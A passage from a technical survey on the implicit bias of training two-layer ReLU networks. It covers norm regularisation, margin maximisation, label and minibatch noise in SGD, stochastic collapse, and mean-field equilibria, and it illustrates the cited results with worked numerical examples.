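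Consider the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2). One neuron can fit them with a bend at x = 2, where the slope rises from 0 to 1. Two neurons can also fit them, with bends at x = 1.5 and x = 2.5 that each add 0.5 to the slope. If the penalty excludes biases, it is 1 for both networks and for a smooth curve made of infinitely many small bends. If biases are included, the penalty is 2.236 for one bend and 2.248 for two. Spreading out a bend increases the penalty because √(1 + τ²) curves upwards as a function of the bend's position τ.

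Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that this holds generally if the network can also add a straight line without increasing the norm. With the biases included, exactly one function that fits the data has the smallest norm, and it has at most n − 1 bends. It is guaranteed to have the fewest bends of any function that fits the data unless joining the points with straight lines gives a stretch of six or more consecutive points that always bends the same way. Data from a function made of a few straight pieces usually have no such stretch, but data from a parabola may. For classification with a single input, the guarantee needs no such condition.

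Leaving the biases out of the norm removes both guarantees. Some of the smallest-norm functions still have few bends, but others have infinitely many. De Dios and Bruna note that their theorems also fail in this case. In an experiment with 200 neurons and an explicit penalty, Boursier and Flammarion obtained two bends, the fewest possible, when the penalty included the biases. When it excluded them, the neurons' directions were scattered. But with small initial weights, both penalties gave few bends. They attribute this to the implicit bias of training, which treats biases like any other weight.

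### What a small norm leaves open

All these theorems limit the number of directions the neurons point in. As Boursier and Flammarion point out, the trained network can still have many non-zero neurons that share a few directions, because splitting a neuron into copies leaves the total norm unchanged.

By the theorems, every neuron in a smallest-norm network either points in one of the useful directions or has zero magnitude. The histogram therefore depends on how many neurons reach those directions and how they share the total, both of which training determines. If most neurons have already aligned, a smallest-norm network might have no small neurons.

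### Classification and convergence in direction

In classification, training without a penalty does favour a small norm, but only in a qualified sense. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the loss on an example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). Here y f(x) is the example's margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The loss is never exactly zero, and once every margin is positive, scaling up all the weights lowers it further, so the weights grow for ever and there is no final network.

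The weights can still converge in direction, meaning that θ/‖θ‖ approaches a fixed vector, where θ is the vector of all the weights. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the simplest case, logistic regression, which is a single neuron with no activation function. If a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient flow converges in direction to the maximum-margin predictor, the unit weight vector whose smallest margin is as large as possible.

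Convergence in direction concerns each neuron's share of the total norm, not its absolute size. If a neuron's magnitude stays at 1 while the others grow without limit, its share goes to zero, so it vanishes in the limiting direction even though it hasn't shrunk.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. A two-layer ReLU network has L = 2, provided its output has no bias. The normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, so it depends only on the direction of the weight vector θ. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow but not gradient descent with finite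 steps.

They also show that any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal solution must satisfy. For a two-layer network, the problem is again to find the smallest sum of magnitudes, but the outputs only have to reach a margin of 1 instead of matching the labels exactly. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that in networks with leaky ReLUs, every neuron is balanced at any point that satisfies the KKT conditions.

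Lyu and Li did not rule out that the weights keep moving between several directions, and they give an example in which the direction circles for ever even though the function is smooth. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that this can't happen in networks built from common parts such as linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so it must converge to a single direction. The proof works for any width and any initial weights, as long as training first reaches a low enough loss.

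### Why the margin may not be the largest

A network can satisfy the KKT conditions without having the smallest norm. Suppose two inputs of length 1 are 100° apart and both have the label 1. A network with two neurons, one pointing at each input, satisfies the conditions. Neither neuron fires on the other's input, so each needs a magnitude of 1 to reach a margin of 1, and the total is 2. But a single neuron pointing halfway between the inputs can reach both margins with a magnitude of 1.56.

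If the network has just two neurons and each fires on a different input at the start, this stays true under gradient flow. Each neuron moves only towards its own input, and because the angle between the inputs is more than 90°, that movement takes it further from firing on the other one. The weights converge in direction to the network with the larger total norm.

A third neuron that fires on both inputs would change the result. When the two examples have equal losses, its growth vector g is 1.29 times as long as that of a neuron that fires on one input. Its magnitude therefore grows exponentially faster, and it eventually dominates.

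The main theorem in Chizat and Bach (2020), *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, applies to infinitely wide networks whose initial neurons cover every direction. In such a network, some neuron is always available to improve the margin, so if training converges in direction, it reaches the largest margin possible for a given variation norm. The theorem assumes this convergence because Ji and Telgarsky's proof covers only networks of finite width.

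The theorem also requires a smoother activation than the ReLU, such as its square. Chizat and Bach have a version for ReLUs, but it replaces the finite dataset with a continuous distribution of inputs and makes an assumption that they call arguably too strong. Ji and Telgarsky prove a finite-width version for squared ReLUs. If, at some point in training, every possible direction has a neuron within a distance ε of it and every neuron is within ε of its final direction, the margin ends within 4ε of the maximum. The number of neurons needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this condition is realistic only for low-dimensional inputs.

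Chizat and Bach trained 1,000 ReLU neurons to separate clusters of points in the plane. When they trained both layers, the boundary between the classes consisted of straight pieces, as we would expect from a network with few directions. When they trained only the output layer, the boundary was smooth. In another run they drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 40, which put the network in the lazy regime. The classifier first approached the solution that lazy training predicts, but with more training it moved to the one with few directions. In classification, large initial weights may therefore only delay the solution with few directions.

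### How slowly the margin grows

The delay can be very long. Lyu and Li prove that ‖θ‖ grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L), where t is the training time. In a two-layer network, the total magnitude is proportional to ‖θ‖² once the neurons are balanced, so it grows like log t. Squaring the training time therefore halves the share of a neuron that has stopped growing. If its share is 10% after a thousand units of time, it reaches 5% after a million and 2.5% after a trillion.

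The growth slows because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits by SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and the normalised margin was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before this, so the maximum-margin theorems, which describe the limit of training, are weak evidence about the neuron sizes we would measure when it stops.

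### Regression has no universal rule

With a squared-error loss, finite weights can fit the labels exactly. The gradient is then zero and training stops, so there is no long final phase that could remove the effect of the initial weights.

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm. Every gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, so the weights always remain one too, and the only such combination that fits the data is the smallest-norm solution. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, show that this result no longer holds when a ReLU is added, even for a single neuron max(0, w·x) with no outgoing weight.

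Their example has three inputs:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s ≤ 0, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. Starting from w = 0, the first two examples push the second weight above zero. The neuron then gives a positive output on the third input, where the label is 0, so gradient flow reduces this error by lowering the second and third weights together. Later, the first two examples pull the second weight down to −1, and the neuron outputs zero on the third input. The third weight then stops changing, because the other two inputs are zero in the third coordinate. It stays at about −0.04 if γ = 1, −0.11 if γ = 2 and −0.21 if γ = 5.

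The final weights therefore depend on an error that disappears during training. Vardi and Shamir use this to show that no function R(w), whether it measures norm, sparsity or anything else, can explain which exact solution gradient flow reaches. Suppose gradient flow always reached the exact solution with the lowest R. The weights (5, −1, s) fit the data for every γ, but gradient flow reaches a different s for each γ, so R must have the same value at all the points it reaches. Rotating the inputs rotates the final weights, and scaling the labels scales them. By combining these changes, Vardi and Shamir link every non-zero weight vector to every other, so R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

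The result rules out an exact rule that depends only on the weights, but it allows approximate rules and rules that also depend on the data. In the example, the norm is less than 0.1% above the minimum. In general, Vardi and Shamir prove that if a single neuron trained from zero fits the data, its final norm is at most twice the smallest possible. This is because gradient flow never moves the weights further from any exact solution. The weights start at a distance of ‖w*‖ from the smallest solution, w*, so they finish within that distance of it.

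Vardi and Shamir extend the impossibility result to a hidden neuron with a trained outgoing weight. In that case, a function of the weights can capture only a preference for balance between the two layers. This version relies on an assumption about the limit of tiny initial weights, which they support with experiments but do not prove. Both versions concern a single neuron, so neither describes how a wide network divides its total magnitude among its neurons.

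### Low rank, few directions and small norm

Another candidate is the rank of the incoming weights, the number of linearly independent directions among them. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) cites a proof by Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2023) that gradient flow is not, in general, biased towards low rank in ReLU networks with several outputs, even with one hidden layer and very small datasets.

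For example, suppose a network with two outputs should give (1, 0) on input x₁ and (0, 1) on input x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are orthonormal. Two neurons pointing along x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can fit this data, since each fires on only one input. Their directions are opposite, so the matrix of their input weights has rank 1.

Gradient flow from tiny weights cannot reach this network. A neuron along x₁ − x₂ has a large negative response to x₂, but when the inputs are orthogonal, gradient flow cannot push a response further below zero. Every neuron that grows must therefore point along x₁, along x₂ or somewhere between them. If all these neurons were parallel, the outputs on the two inputs would be proportional to each other. The targets are not proportional, so the rank must be 2.

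In this case, low rank and small norm conflict. The rank-1 network has a total magnitude of about 2.83, while the network with two neurons along x₁ and x₂ has a total magnitude of only 2. Both networks have two neurons, so training can fail to minimise rank and still use few neurons.

Chistikov and colleagues study a case where the conflict goes the other way. The labels come from a single "teacher" neuron, and every input is within 45° of the teacher's direction. Starting from small balanced weights, all the neurons with positive outgoing weights that fire on at least one input align with each other, and those with negative outgoing weights stop firing. The aligned neurons then grow and turn together until they match the teacher. As the initial weights go to zero, the trained network approaches one in which every non-zero neuron is a positive multiple of the teacher, so its rank and effective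 width are both 1.

Surprisingly, this network doesn't always have the smallest norm. Chistikov and colleagues prove that, when the angles between the inputs satisfy a certain condition, some network of rank 2 has a smaller one. For example, take the inputs (1, 0.5, 0.6), (1, −0.75, 0.6) and (1, 0, 0.7), and let the teacher be max(0, x₁), where x₁ is now the first coordinate. All three labels are 1, and the teacher has a magnitude of 1. The function

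max(0, 0.79x₁ − 0.04x₂ + 0.3x₃) + 0.1 max(0, x₂)

also equals 1 on all three inputs. Its two neurons have magnitudes of about 0.846 and 0.1, for a total of 0.946. Tilting the main neuron saves more than the small correcting neuron costs.

The minimum-norm conjecture of Boursier and colleagues therefore fails even when training fits the data perfectly. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that the conjecture seemed plausible because the function with the smallest norm is often also the one with the fewest neurons. When the two differ, as here, training can produce a network whose neurons point in fewer directions but whose norm is larger.

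With random initial weights, at least about a quarter of the neurons in a wide network join the aligned group, so here too the network can have fewer directions without having fewer large neurons.

### Nearly orthogonal data

Random high-dimensional inputs are almost orthogonal, so we might expect training on them to come close to the smallest norm. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how close it comes for two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights fixed at +1 and −1, trained by gradient descent with finite steps. With high probability, the positive neuron learns to fit all the positive labels and the negative neuron all the negative ones.

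The distance between each neuron's final weights and the smallest-norm solution scales as √(n/‖λ‖₁), where ‖λ‖₁ is the average squared length of an input. If every coordinate has variance 1, the scaling becomes √(n/d). The theorem requires d to be at least a large constant times n², so the distance is small. Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close but not identical.

However, the solutions also have small norms. With 100 examples, half of them positive, and 10,000 dimensions, each input has a norm of about 100, so the smallest weights that fit the 50 positive labels of 1 have a norm of about √50/100, or 0.07. Like the gap, this norm scales as √(n/d), so the gap remains a roughly constant fraction of the solution's norm as the dimension grows, though the constants in the theorem may make that fraction small.

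The gap comes from the same kind of leftover as in Vardi and Shamir's example. Lai and colleagues start both neurons with small weights that make them fire on every example. In the first step, each example with a negative label pushes the positive neuron away from that input, and the neuron stops firing on it. The example can then no longer affect the neuron, so the effect of the first push remains, though the smallest-norm solution need not contain it. The theorem requires a step size above a fixed multiple of 1/‖λ‖₁, so the push does not shrink to zero as it would in gradient flow.

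Starting with every neuron firing on every example also avoids a problem with random initial weights. In Lai and colleagues' simulations with a single neuron, a neuron that did not fire on a positive example at the start never began to, and training stopped at a local minimum. A wider network could fit such examples with other neurons, but the theorem covers at most one neuron of each sign, so it cannot show whether surplus neurons would stay small.

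## Does the randomness of SGD shrink neurons?

Most of the theorems so far describe training without randomness, where surplus neurons start small and never grow. SGD adds a random error to every step, which could also shrink neurons that start out large. This happens in simple models if the data don't require those neurons. Experiments on ReLU networks mostly show neurons firing on fewer inputs, and few of these experiments measured the neurons' norms.

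### Noise in proportion to size

If we multiply a number at each step by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, its expected value stays the same because the two factors average 1. But one step of each kind multiplies the number by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 500 steps of each kind, the number has fallen to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its starting value.

The average over many runs still equals the starting value. About 5% of runs end above it, some far above, and these offset the runs that end near zero.

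The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here B is Brownian motion (a random walk with infinitely small steps), μ is the average growth rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2. The ζ²/2 appears because log(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. A gain of u and a loss of u cancel in the first term, but each also lowers the logarithm by u²/2. If μ is less than ζ²/2, θ goes to zero, even when μ is positive. Our example has μ = 0 and ζ = 0.1, so the logarithm falls by about 0.005 per step on average, or 5 over 1,000 steps. This leaves a typical θ at e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its starting value.

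This depends on the noise shrinking along with the number. If we instead add or subtract 0.1 at each step, the number tends to end up further and further from where it started.

### Where the factor comes from

When SGD takes a step on example i, a ReLU neuron that fires on it changes by

Δa_j = −η r_i (w_j·x_i) and Δw_j = −η r_i a_j x_i.

Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so doubling all of the neuron's weights doubles both changes. A random error in r_i, for example from a randomly altered label, therefore produces noise proportional to the neuron's size. If the neuron has a single input equal to 1, and a and w are equal and positive, the step multiplies both by 1 − η r_i. With a learning rate of 0.1 and random errors of ±1, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1.

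A consistent error that the neuron could reduce counteracts the shrinkage. If that error has size β, the factors become 1 + 0.1(β ± 1), and the logarithm of each weight changes by about 0.1β − 0.005 per step on average. The neuron typically shrinks if β is below 0.05 and grows if β is above 0.05. When a neuron that the network needs starts to shrink, the error increases until the neuron stops shrinking. Shrinking a surplus neuron leaves no such error, because other neurons already fit the data.

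Noise proportional to a neuron's size is not enough to guarantee shrinkage, because with more than one input, noise can also make the neuron larger. A step at right angles to a vector always lengthens it. If the step is 10% of the vector's length, the length is multiplied by √1.01, or about 1.005. If proportional noise were equally strong in all directions, the shrinking and lengthening would cancel in two dimensions, and the vector would typically grow in three or more.

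The neurons also share their random errors. If one neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's, their updates have the same ratio, so the ratio of their weights never changes. A hundred identical copies of a neuron therefore stay identical however noisy the training is. Noise can shrink a whole group of unneeded copies, but it can't shrink all but one of them.

### Keeping the noise alive

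Minibatch noise is equivalent to a particular kind of label noise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) shows this for squared-error loss when each step uses one of n examples. Suppose we change the chosen example's label so that its error is n times as large, and set every other label to the network's current output, so that its error is zero. The full-batch gradient, which averages over all n examples, then equals the SGD gradient. These label changes average to zero over the random choice of example, and their variance is proportional to the loss.

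The noise therefore fades as an overparameterised network fits its data. It persists if the learning rate is too large for the loss to settle, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call loss stabilisation. For example, suppose we train a single number θ with the loss ¼(1 − θ²)², which is zero when θ² = 1. With a learning rate of 1.2, θ ends up jumping between 0.73 and 1.14 instead of settling at 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a version of this for random inputs, in which the loss stays between two positive bounds at every step. Training fits the data only once the learning rate is lower.

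They model this plateau as full-batch gradient descent with label noise of constant strength. The best-understood case is the diagonal linear network, where the coefficient of input k is a product u_k v_k. The noise in u_k is proportional to v_k and the noise in v_k to u_k, so each pair behaves like our neuron with a single input. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion analysed similar noise in 2022 and proved that, under conditions that make it possible to recover a sparse solution, unneeded coefficients shrink to zero exponentially fast while the needed ones stay close to their correct values.

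Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such a network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. The longer they kept the learning rate high, the fewer non-zero coefficients remained and the lower the test error, even though the training loss seemed to have stopped improving.

For ReLU networks they have only a conjecture, which is that the noise reduces the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. For neuron j, the squared derivatives add up to

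Σ_i [(w_j·x_i)² + a_j²‖x_i‖²],

where the sum covers only the examples on which the neuron fires. Smaller weights reduce this sum, but so does firing on fewer examples.

The experiments on this conjecture used no weight decay. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 100 ReLU neurons on 12 points with a single input, and found that a longer plateau gave a function with fewer bends. The rank of the matrix of derivatives also fell, as did the average share of neurons with non-zero activations, counting neurons with highly correlated activations as one. They report that the rank fell because of zero activations, not zero weights. So in this network, noise simplified the function without removing the surplus weights.

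They also trained DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network, to classify images. In the last block of layers, the share of distinct non-zero activations was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. They did not report the neurons' norms, and this measure combines condensation with activation sparsity, either of which a neuron can contribute to while keeping a large norm.

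### Label noise after the network fits the data

If training adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step, the noise continues even when the network fits the original labels exactly. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied what happens next. For smooth models with a squared-error loss, they prove that an exact solution attracts nearby weights only if it is a local minimum, among exact solutions, of

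R(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖∇_θ f(x_i)‖².

This is the average squared length of the vector of derivatives. In a two-layer ReLU network, it is the sum in the previous formula, added over all neurons and divided by n.

R does not determine how many neurons are large. Splitting a neuron into 100 copies, each with all its weights a tenth as large, changes neither R nor the total norm. A dead neuron contributes nothing to R, however large its weights are.

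Because the ReLU is not smooth, Blanc and colleagues treat ReLU networks with a single input separately. They show that if the function switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than fitting the data requires, a tiny change to the weights lowers R without changing the fit. This limits the number of switches, but not the number of neurons that together produce the function.

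They trained networks on 12 points. Without label noise, the fitted curves were irregular and depended on the initial weights, whereas with label noise they were simple for all ten random starts. A network with label noise first fitted the points closely, and its curve then simplified much more slowly. The final curve had length 4.3, compared with 5.2 without label noise.

Blanc and colleagues found no such effect in ReLU networks in which only one layer is trained. This fits the account of proportional noise, because the noise in an outgoing weight depends on the incoming weights. If those are fixed, the noise no longer shrinks along with the outgoing weight.

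### Neurons that fire less often

Random labels also make neurons fire less often in classification. In the experiments of *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, the share of neurons active on a typical input fell by between about two fifths and three quarters:

| Task | Network | Labels | Active without noise | Active with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two nested cubes | 240 hidden neurons | 20% replaced at random | 40% | 20% |
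| MNIST digits | 600 hidden neurons | 10% replaced at random | 25% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-20, layer before the output | Smoothed by 10% | 46.9% | 27.5% |

Label smoothing gives every class a small share of the label instead of sometimes replacing the label. In the cube task, which has 60 inputs, random labels also reduced test error from 49% to 21%.

The paper attributes the shrinking weights to misclassified examples rather than proportional noise. It proves that a small enough step on a misclassified example reduces the squared norm of every layer, and random labels keep supplying such examples. We can see why from the gradient formulas for a two-layer network. To first order in the learning rate, the step changes each layer's squared norm by −2η r_i f(x_i), which is negative when the classification is wrong because r_i and f(x_i) then have the same sign. The result concerns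 whole layers, and the incoming norm of a single neuron can still grow.

On MNIST, the neurons also fired less often when only one layer was trained. Blanc and colleagues' effect disappears in that case, so noise probably reduces firing in more than one way.

The clearest comparison of different kinds of noise comes from neuroscience. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2023) wanted to explain why brain cells gradually change what they respond to, even when an animal's surroundings stay the same. They trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to predict what an agent in a corridor would see next, and kept training it long after the loss had levelled off. The hidden layer slowly became sparser, and they found a similar trend in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats.

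They then varied the task, the activation function and the learning rule in 1,151 simulations. Plain gradient descent without noise changed nothing after the initial fit. In 362 of the simulations they compared label noise with update noise, which adds a random number to every weight at each step. Both kinds reduced the share of non-zero activations, but the number of neurons that fired on at least one input fell much more under update noise.

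Ratzon and colleagues link this to the flatness of the loss. Small changes to the weights of an inactive neuron do not affect the output, so a network with many inactive neurons is less sensitive to update noise. Label noise favours a different kind of flatness, which a network can reach while most of its neurons still fire on some inputs.

Neither kind of noise tends to shrink a dead neuron. Label noise leaves its weights unchanged, and update noise moves them randomly, which increases their squared norm on average. Ratzon and colleagues measured only activity, so their simulations show that noise can produce dead neurons but not that it makes neurons small.

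### Stochastic collapse

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of weights that SGD cannot leave. If a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, their gradients are zero on every minibatch, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the network is equivalent to one with fewer neurons. The paper notes that ReLU networks may have more of these sets because of their rescaling symmetry.

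Random initial weights almost never lie exactly in such a set, so what matters is whether noise moves nearby weights towards it. Chen and colleagues call this movement stochastic collapse. For a single weight θ, let L″ be the curvature of the loss at zero and D″ the curvature of the noise term, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The weight collapses if it starts close enough to zero and

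L″ + ½D″ > 0.

This is the same condition as for geometric Brownian motion, with L″ = −μ and D″ = ζ². It can hold even when zero is a local maximum of the loss, where gradient flow would make the weight grow. For several weights, Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition, and noise perpendicular to the direction of collapse makes that condition harder to meet.

They apply the theory to one neuron with a single input and a smooth activation σ, trained with label noise of strength ζ. It collapses if

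ηζ²|σ′(0)|/2 > |Σ x_i y_i| / Σ x_i².

The right-hand side is the steepness of the best straight line through the origin. With η = 0.1, ζ = 1 and σ′(0) = 1, the threshold is 0.05, as in our earlier calculation. To remove a neuron that must fit a line of slope 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 4.5, several times the size of typical labels. Realistic noise is therefore much more likely to remove surplus neurons than necessary ones.

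Lowering the learning rate can reverse a collapse. Suppose the slope is 0.04, just below the threshold. At a learning rate of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight falls by about 0.001 per step, so 10,000 steps shrink the weight by a factor of about 22,000. If we then reduce the learning rate to 0.01, the logarithm rises by about 0.00035 per step, and the weight takes nearly 29,000 steps to recover. A neuron that is small when training ends may not have had time to grow back. Chen and colleagues use the same argument to explain why a long period at a high learning rate can improve generalisation, since it delays learning weak patterns that are mostly noise.

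#### How often neurons vanished

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two deep image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, after replacing the ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative. They called a neuron vanishing if the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest in its layer. They removed these neurons, merged nearly identical ones and plotted the share that remained. This share usually fell as the learning rate increased, and fell further with longer training. But they did not report separate counts of vanishing and merged neurons, so we can't tell how often noise made neurons small.

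All these runs also used weight decay of 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.1, used in some of the VGG-16 runs, decay alone would shrink a neuron with no gradient to about 0.7% of its size in 100,000 steps, and the momentum they used would make this about ten times faster. A higher learning rate increases both the noise and the decay per step, so the trend with learning rate doesn't separate their effects.

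Chen and colleagues' runs with added label noise are better evidence, because the learning rate and weight decay stayed fixed. More label noise left fewer independent neurons. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, although the theory predicts that a smaller batch acts like a higher learning rate. They suspect the irregularity came from how they sampled the minibatches and randomly altered the images.

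Even when noise doesn't eliminate a neuron, it keeps changing the neuron's size. Long training may therefore lead to a stable distribution of sizes instead of fixed weights. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* studies this long-run behaviour in very wide networks.

### A test that measures norms

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) track the norms of individual neurons. Their network has no activation function and starts in the lazy regime, with incoming norms of about 1 and much smaller outgoing weights. They prove that label noise gradually shrinks the incoming weights of every neuron until the network leaves the lazy regime. In their simulations, the neurons then align with the solution that generated the data.

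The shrinkage comes from the imbalance between the layers. One step changes ‖w_j‖² − a_j² by

η² r_i² [a_j²‖x_i‖² − (w_j·x_i)²].

While a_j is small, the second term in the brackets is usually larger, so the difference falls. Label noise keeps r_i away from zero, and the small decreases add up.

However, a neuron's incoming norm can fall without its magnitude falling. If noise balanced a neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 and a = 0.01 so that both became 0.1, the incoming norm would drop tenfold but the magnitude would stay the same. The theorem also applies to every neuron, so it doesn't explain why a few end up much larger than the others.

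Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. Test accuracy improved by about 1.5 percentage points. When they pruned the networks to the same share of weights, those trained with label noise stayed more accurate. Label noise made these networks easier to compress without any explicit penalty, but the pruning removed individual weights, so the networks may have kept most of their neurons.

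### Sparse networks without noise

Full-batch training can produce sparse networks too, so sparsity in a network trained by SGD isn't necessarily caused by noise. Town and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent in their experiments with orthogonal inputs, where tiny initial weights are enough to make neurons grow one at a time.

Large steps can also reduce firing without any randomness. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023) studies full-batch training on inputs with one informative coordinate hidden among noisy ones. A neuron with a negative bias can filter out most of the noise because it fires only when its input is large. In a simplified network with 200 inputs, the bias stayed close to zero at learning rates below about 0.0006. Above that value, the outgoing weights oscillated and the bias became clearly negative. The paper proves that this threshold exists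 in an approximate version of the network. The biases also decreased steadily in a ResNet-18 trained with full batches on CIFAR-10.

This is an alternative explanation for the activation sparsity that Andriushchenko and colleagues found at large learning rates. It doesn't explain small norms, because a more negative bias increases the norm of a neuron's incoming weights if we count the bias as one of them.

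Andriushchenko and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent in diagonal linear networks, where sparsity does mean small weights. With large steps, full-batch gradient descent can find a sparse solution for some data, such as inputs with a nonzero mean. In general, though, it did not reach the sparsest solution, so large steps alone don't replace SGD's noise in this model.

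## What distribution of neurons does long noisy training reach?

If noise continues throughout training, the weights keep changing, but their probability distribution can settle. Theorists can study this final distribution without following training step by step. Their results explain why neurons in a very wide network would share a few directions, but they don't predict that most neurons end up small. The theorems also assume Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every weight, unlike SGD's own noise.

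### A network as a cloud of neurons

The mean-field view starts by dividing the network's output by the number of neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x).

The output is now an average over neurons. Swapping two neurons doesn't change it, so we only need to know what share of the neurons has each combination of weights. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) proves that, as the width grows and the steps shrink, this distribution follows a partial differential equation. The approximation is good when the network has many more neurons than each neuron has weights and the steps are small enough. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) gives guarantees that don't depend on the dimension, but these don't cover noisy SGD with unbounded activations such as the ReLU.

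The width m does not appear in the equation, so doubling the width of an already wide network keeps the share of neurons of each size the same and doubles the numbers of both large and small neurons.

Mei and colleagues checked their equation against the norms of 800 neurons in a network trained to separate two clouds of points in 40 dimensions. The clouds had the same centre but different spreads. The activation was a ramp between two constant values, and every outgoing weight was 1. The equation closely predicted the histogram of incoming norms throughout training. For some spreads, the lowest possible error requires all the neurons to have the same norm and to point evenly in every direction, because the data look the same from every direction. Mean-field training therefore does not inherently favour a few large neurons.

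### The equilibrium equation

To obtain an equilibrium, Mei and colleagues add weight decay of strength λ and a small Gaussian random number to every weight at each step. The temperature T sets the variance of these random numbers. Training then lowers a quantity called the free energy:

½ (mean squared error) + (λ/2) (average squared norm of a neuron) − T (entropy).

The entropy is larger when the neurons are more spread out. For smooth, bounded activations, Mei and colleagues prove that exactly one density minimises the free energy, and that training converges to it from almost any starting distribution. This density has the form of a Boltzmann distribution from physics:

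ρ(a, w) ∝ exp(−V(a, w)/T), with

V(a, w) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i a max(0, w·x_i) + (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²).

Here r_i is the network's error on example i, its output minus the label. The equation is self-consistent, in that the errors determine the density, which determines the network's output and so the errors.

We can see from V where large neurons can exist. Take all the neurons that fire on a particular set of examples, and let g be −(1/n) Σ r_i x_i over that set. This is the vector that governed early growth, with the remaining errors in place of the labels. For a balanced neuron of magnitude M with a positive outgoing weight, at an angle φ to g,

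V = (λ − ‖g‖ cos φ) M.

(If the outgoing weight is negative, −g replaces g.) We can think of ‖g‖ cos φ as the pull of the data on the neuron. If the pull is weaker than λ, V increases with M, and at low temperature almost all neurons in that direction are close to zero. If the pull were stronger than λ, neurons in that direction would keep growing, which would reduce the errors and weaken the pull. So as the temperature goes to zero, neurons can keep a substantial magnitude only in directions where the pull equals λ.

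### At most three bends between neighbouring points

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study the case where the input is a single number. They prove that, as the noise goes to zero, the function at equilibrium becomes a series of straight pieces with at most three bends between two neighbouring training inputs, even though an infinitely wide network could bend everywhere and produce a smooth curve.

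A neuron that bends at τ has incoming weights proportional to (1, −τ) or (−1, τ), whose length is √(1 + τ²). For neurons that fire to the right of their bend, the pull can equal λ only if

|Aτ − B| = √(1 + τ²),

where A and B depend on the errors at the training inputs to the right of τ. While τ moves between two neighbouring inputs, those errors stay the same, and so do A and B. At equilibrium the pull never exceeds λ, so the quadratic 1 + τ² − (Aτ − B)² cannot be negative anywhere in the gap. It can therefore touch zero at one point inside the gap, or at one or both ends. Neurons that fire to the left have a quadratic of their own. Three bends are possible only if two lie exactly at the training inputs and one lies between them.

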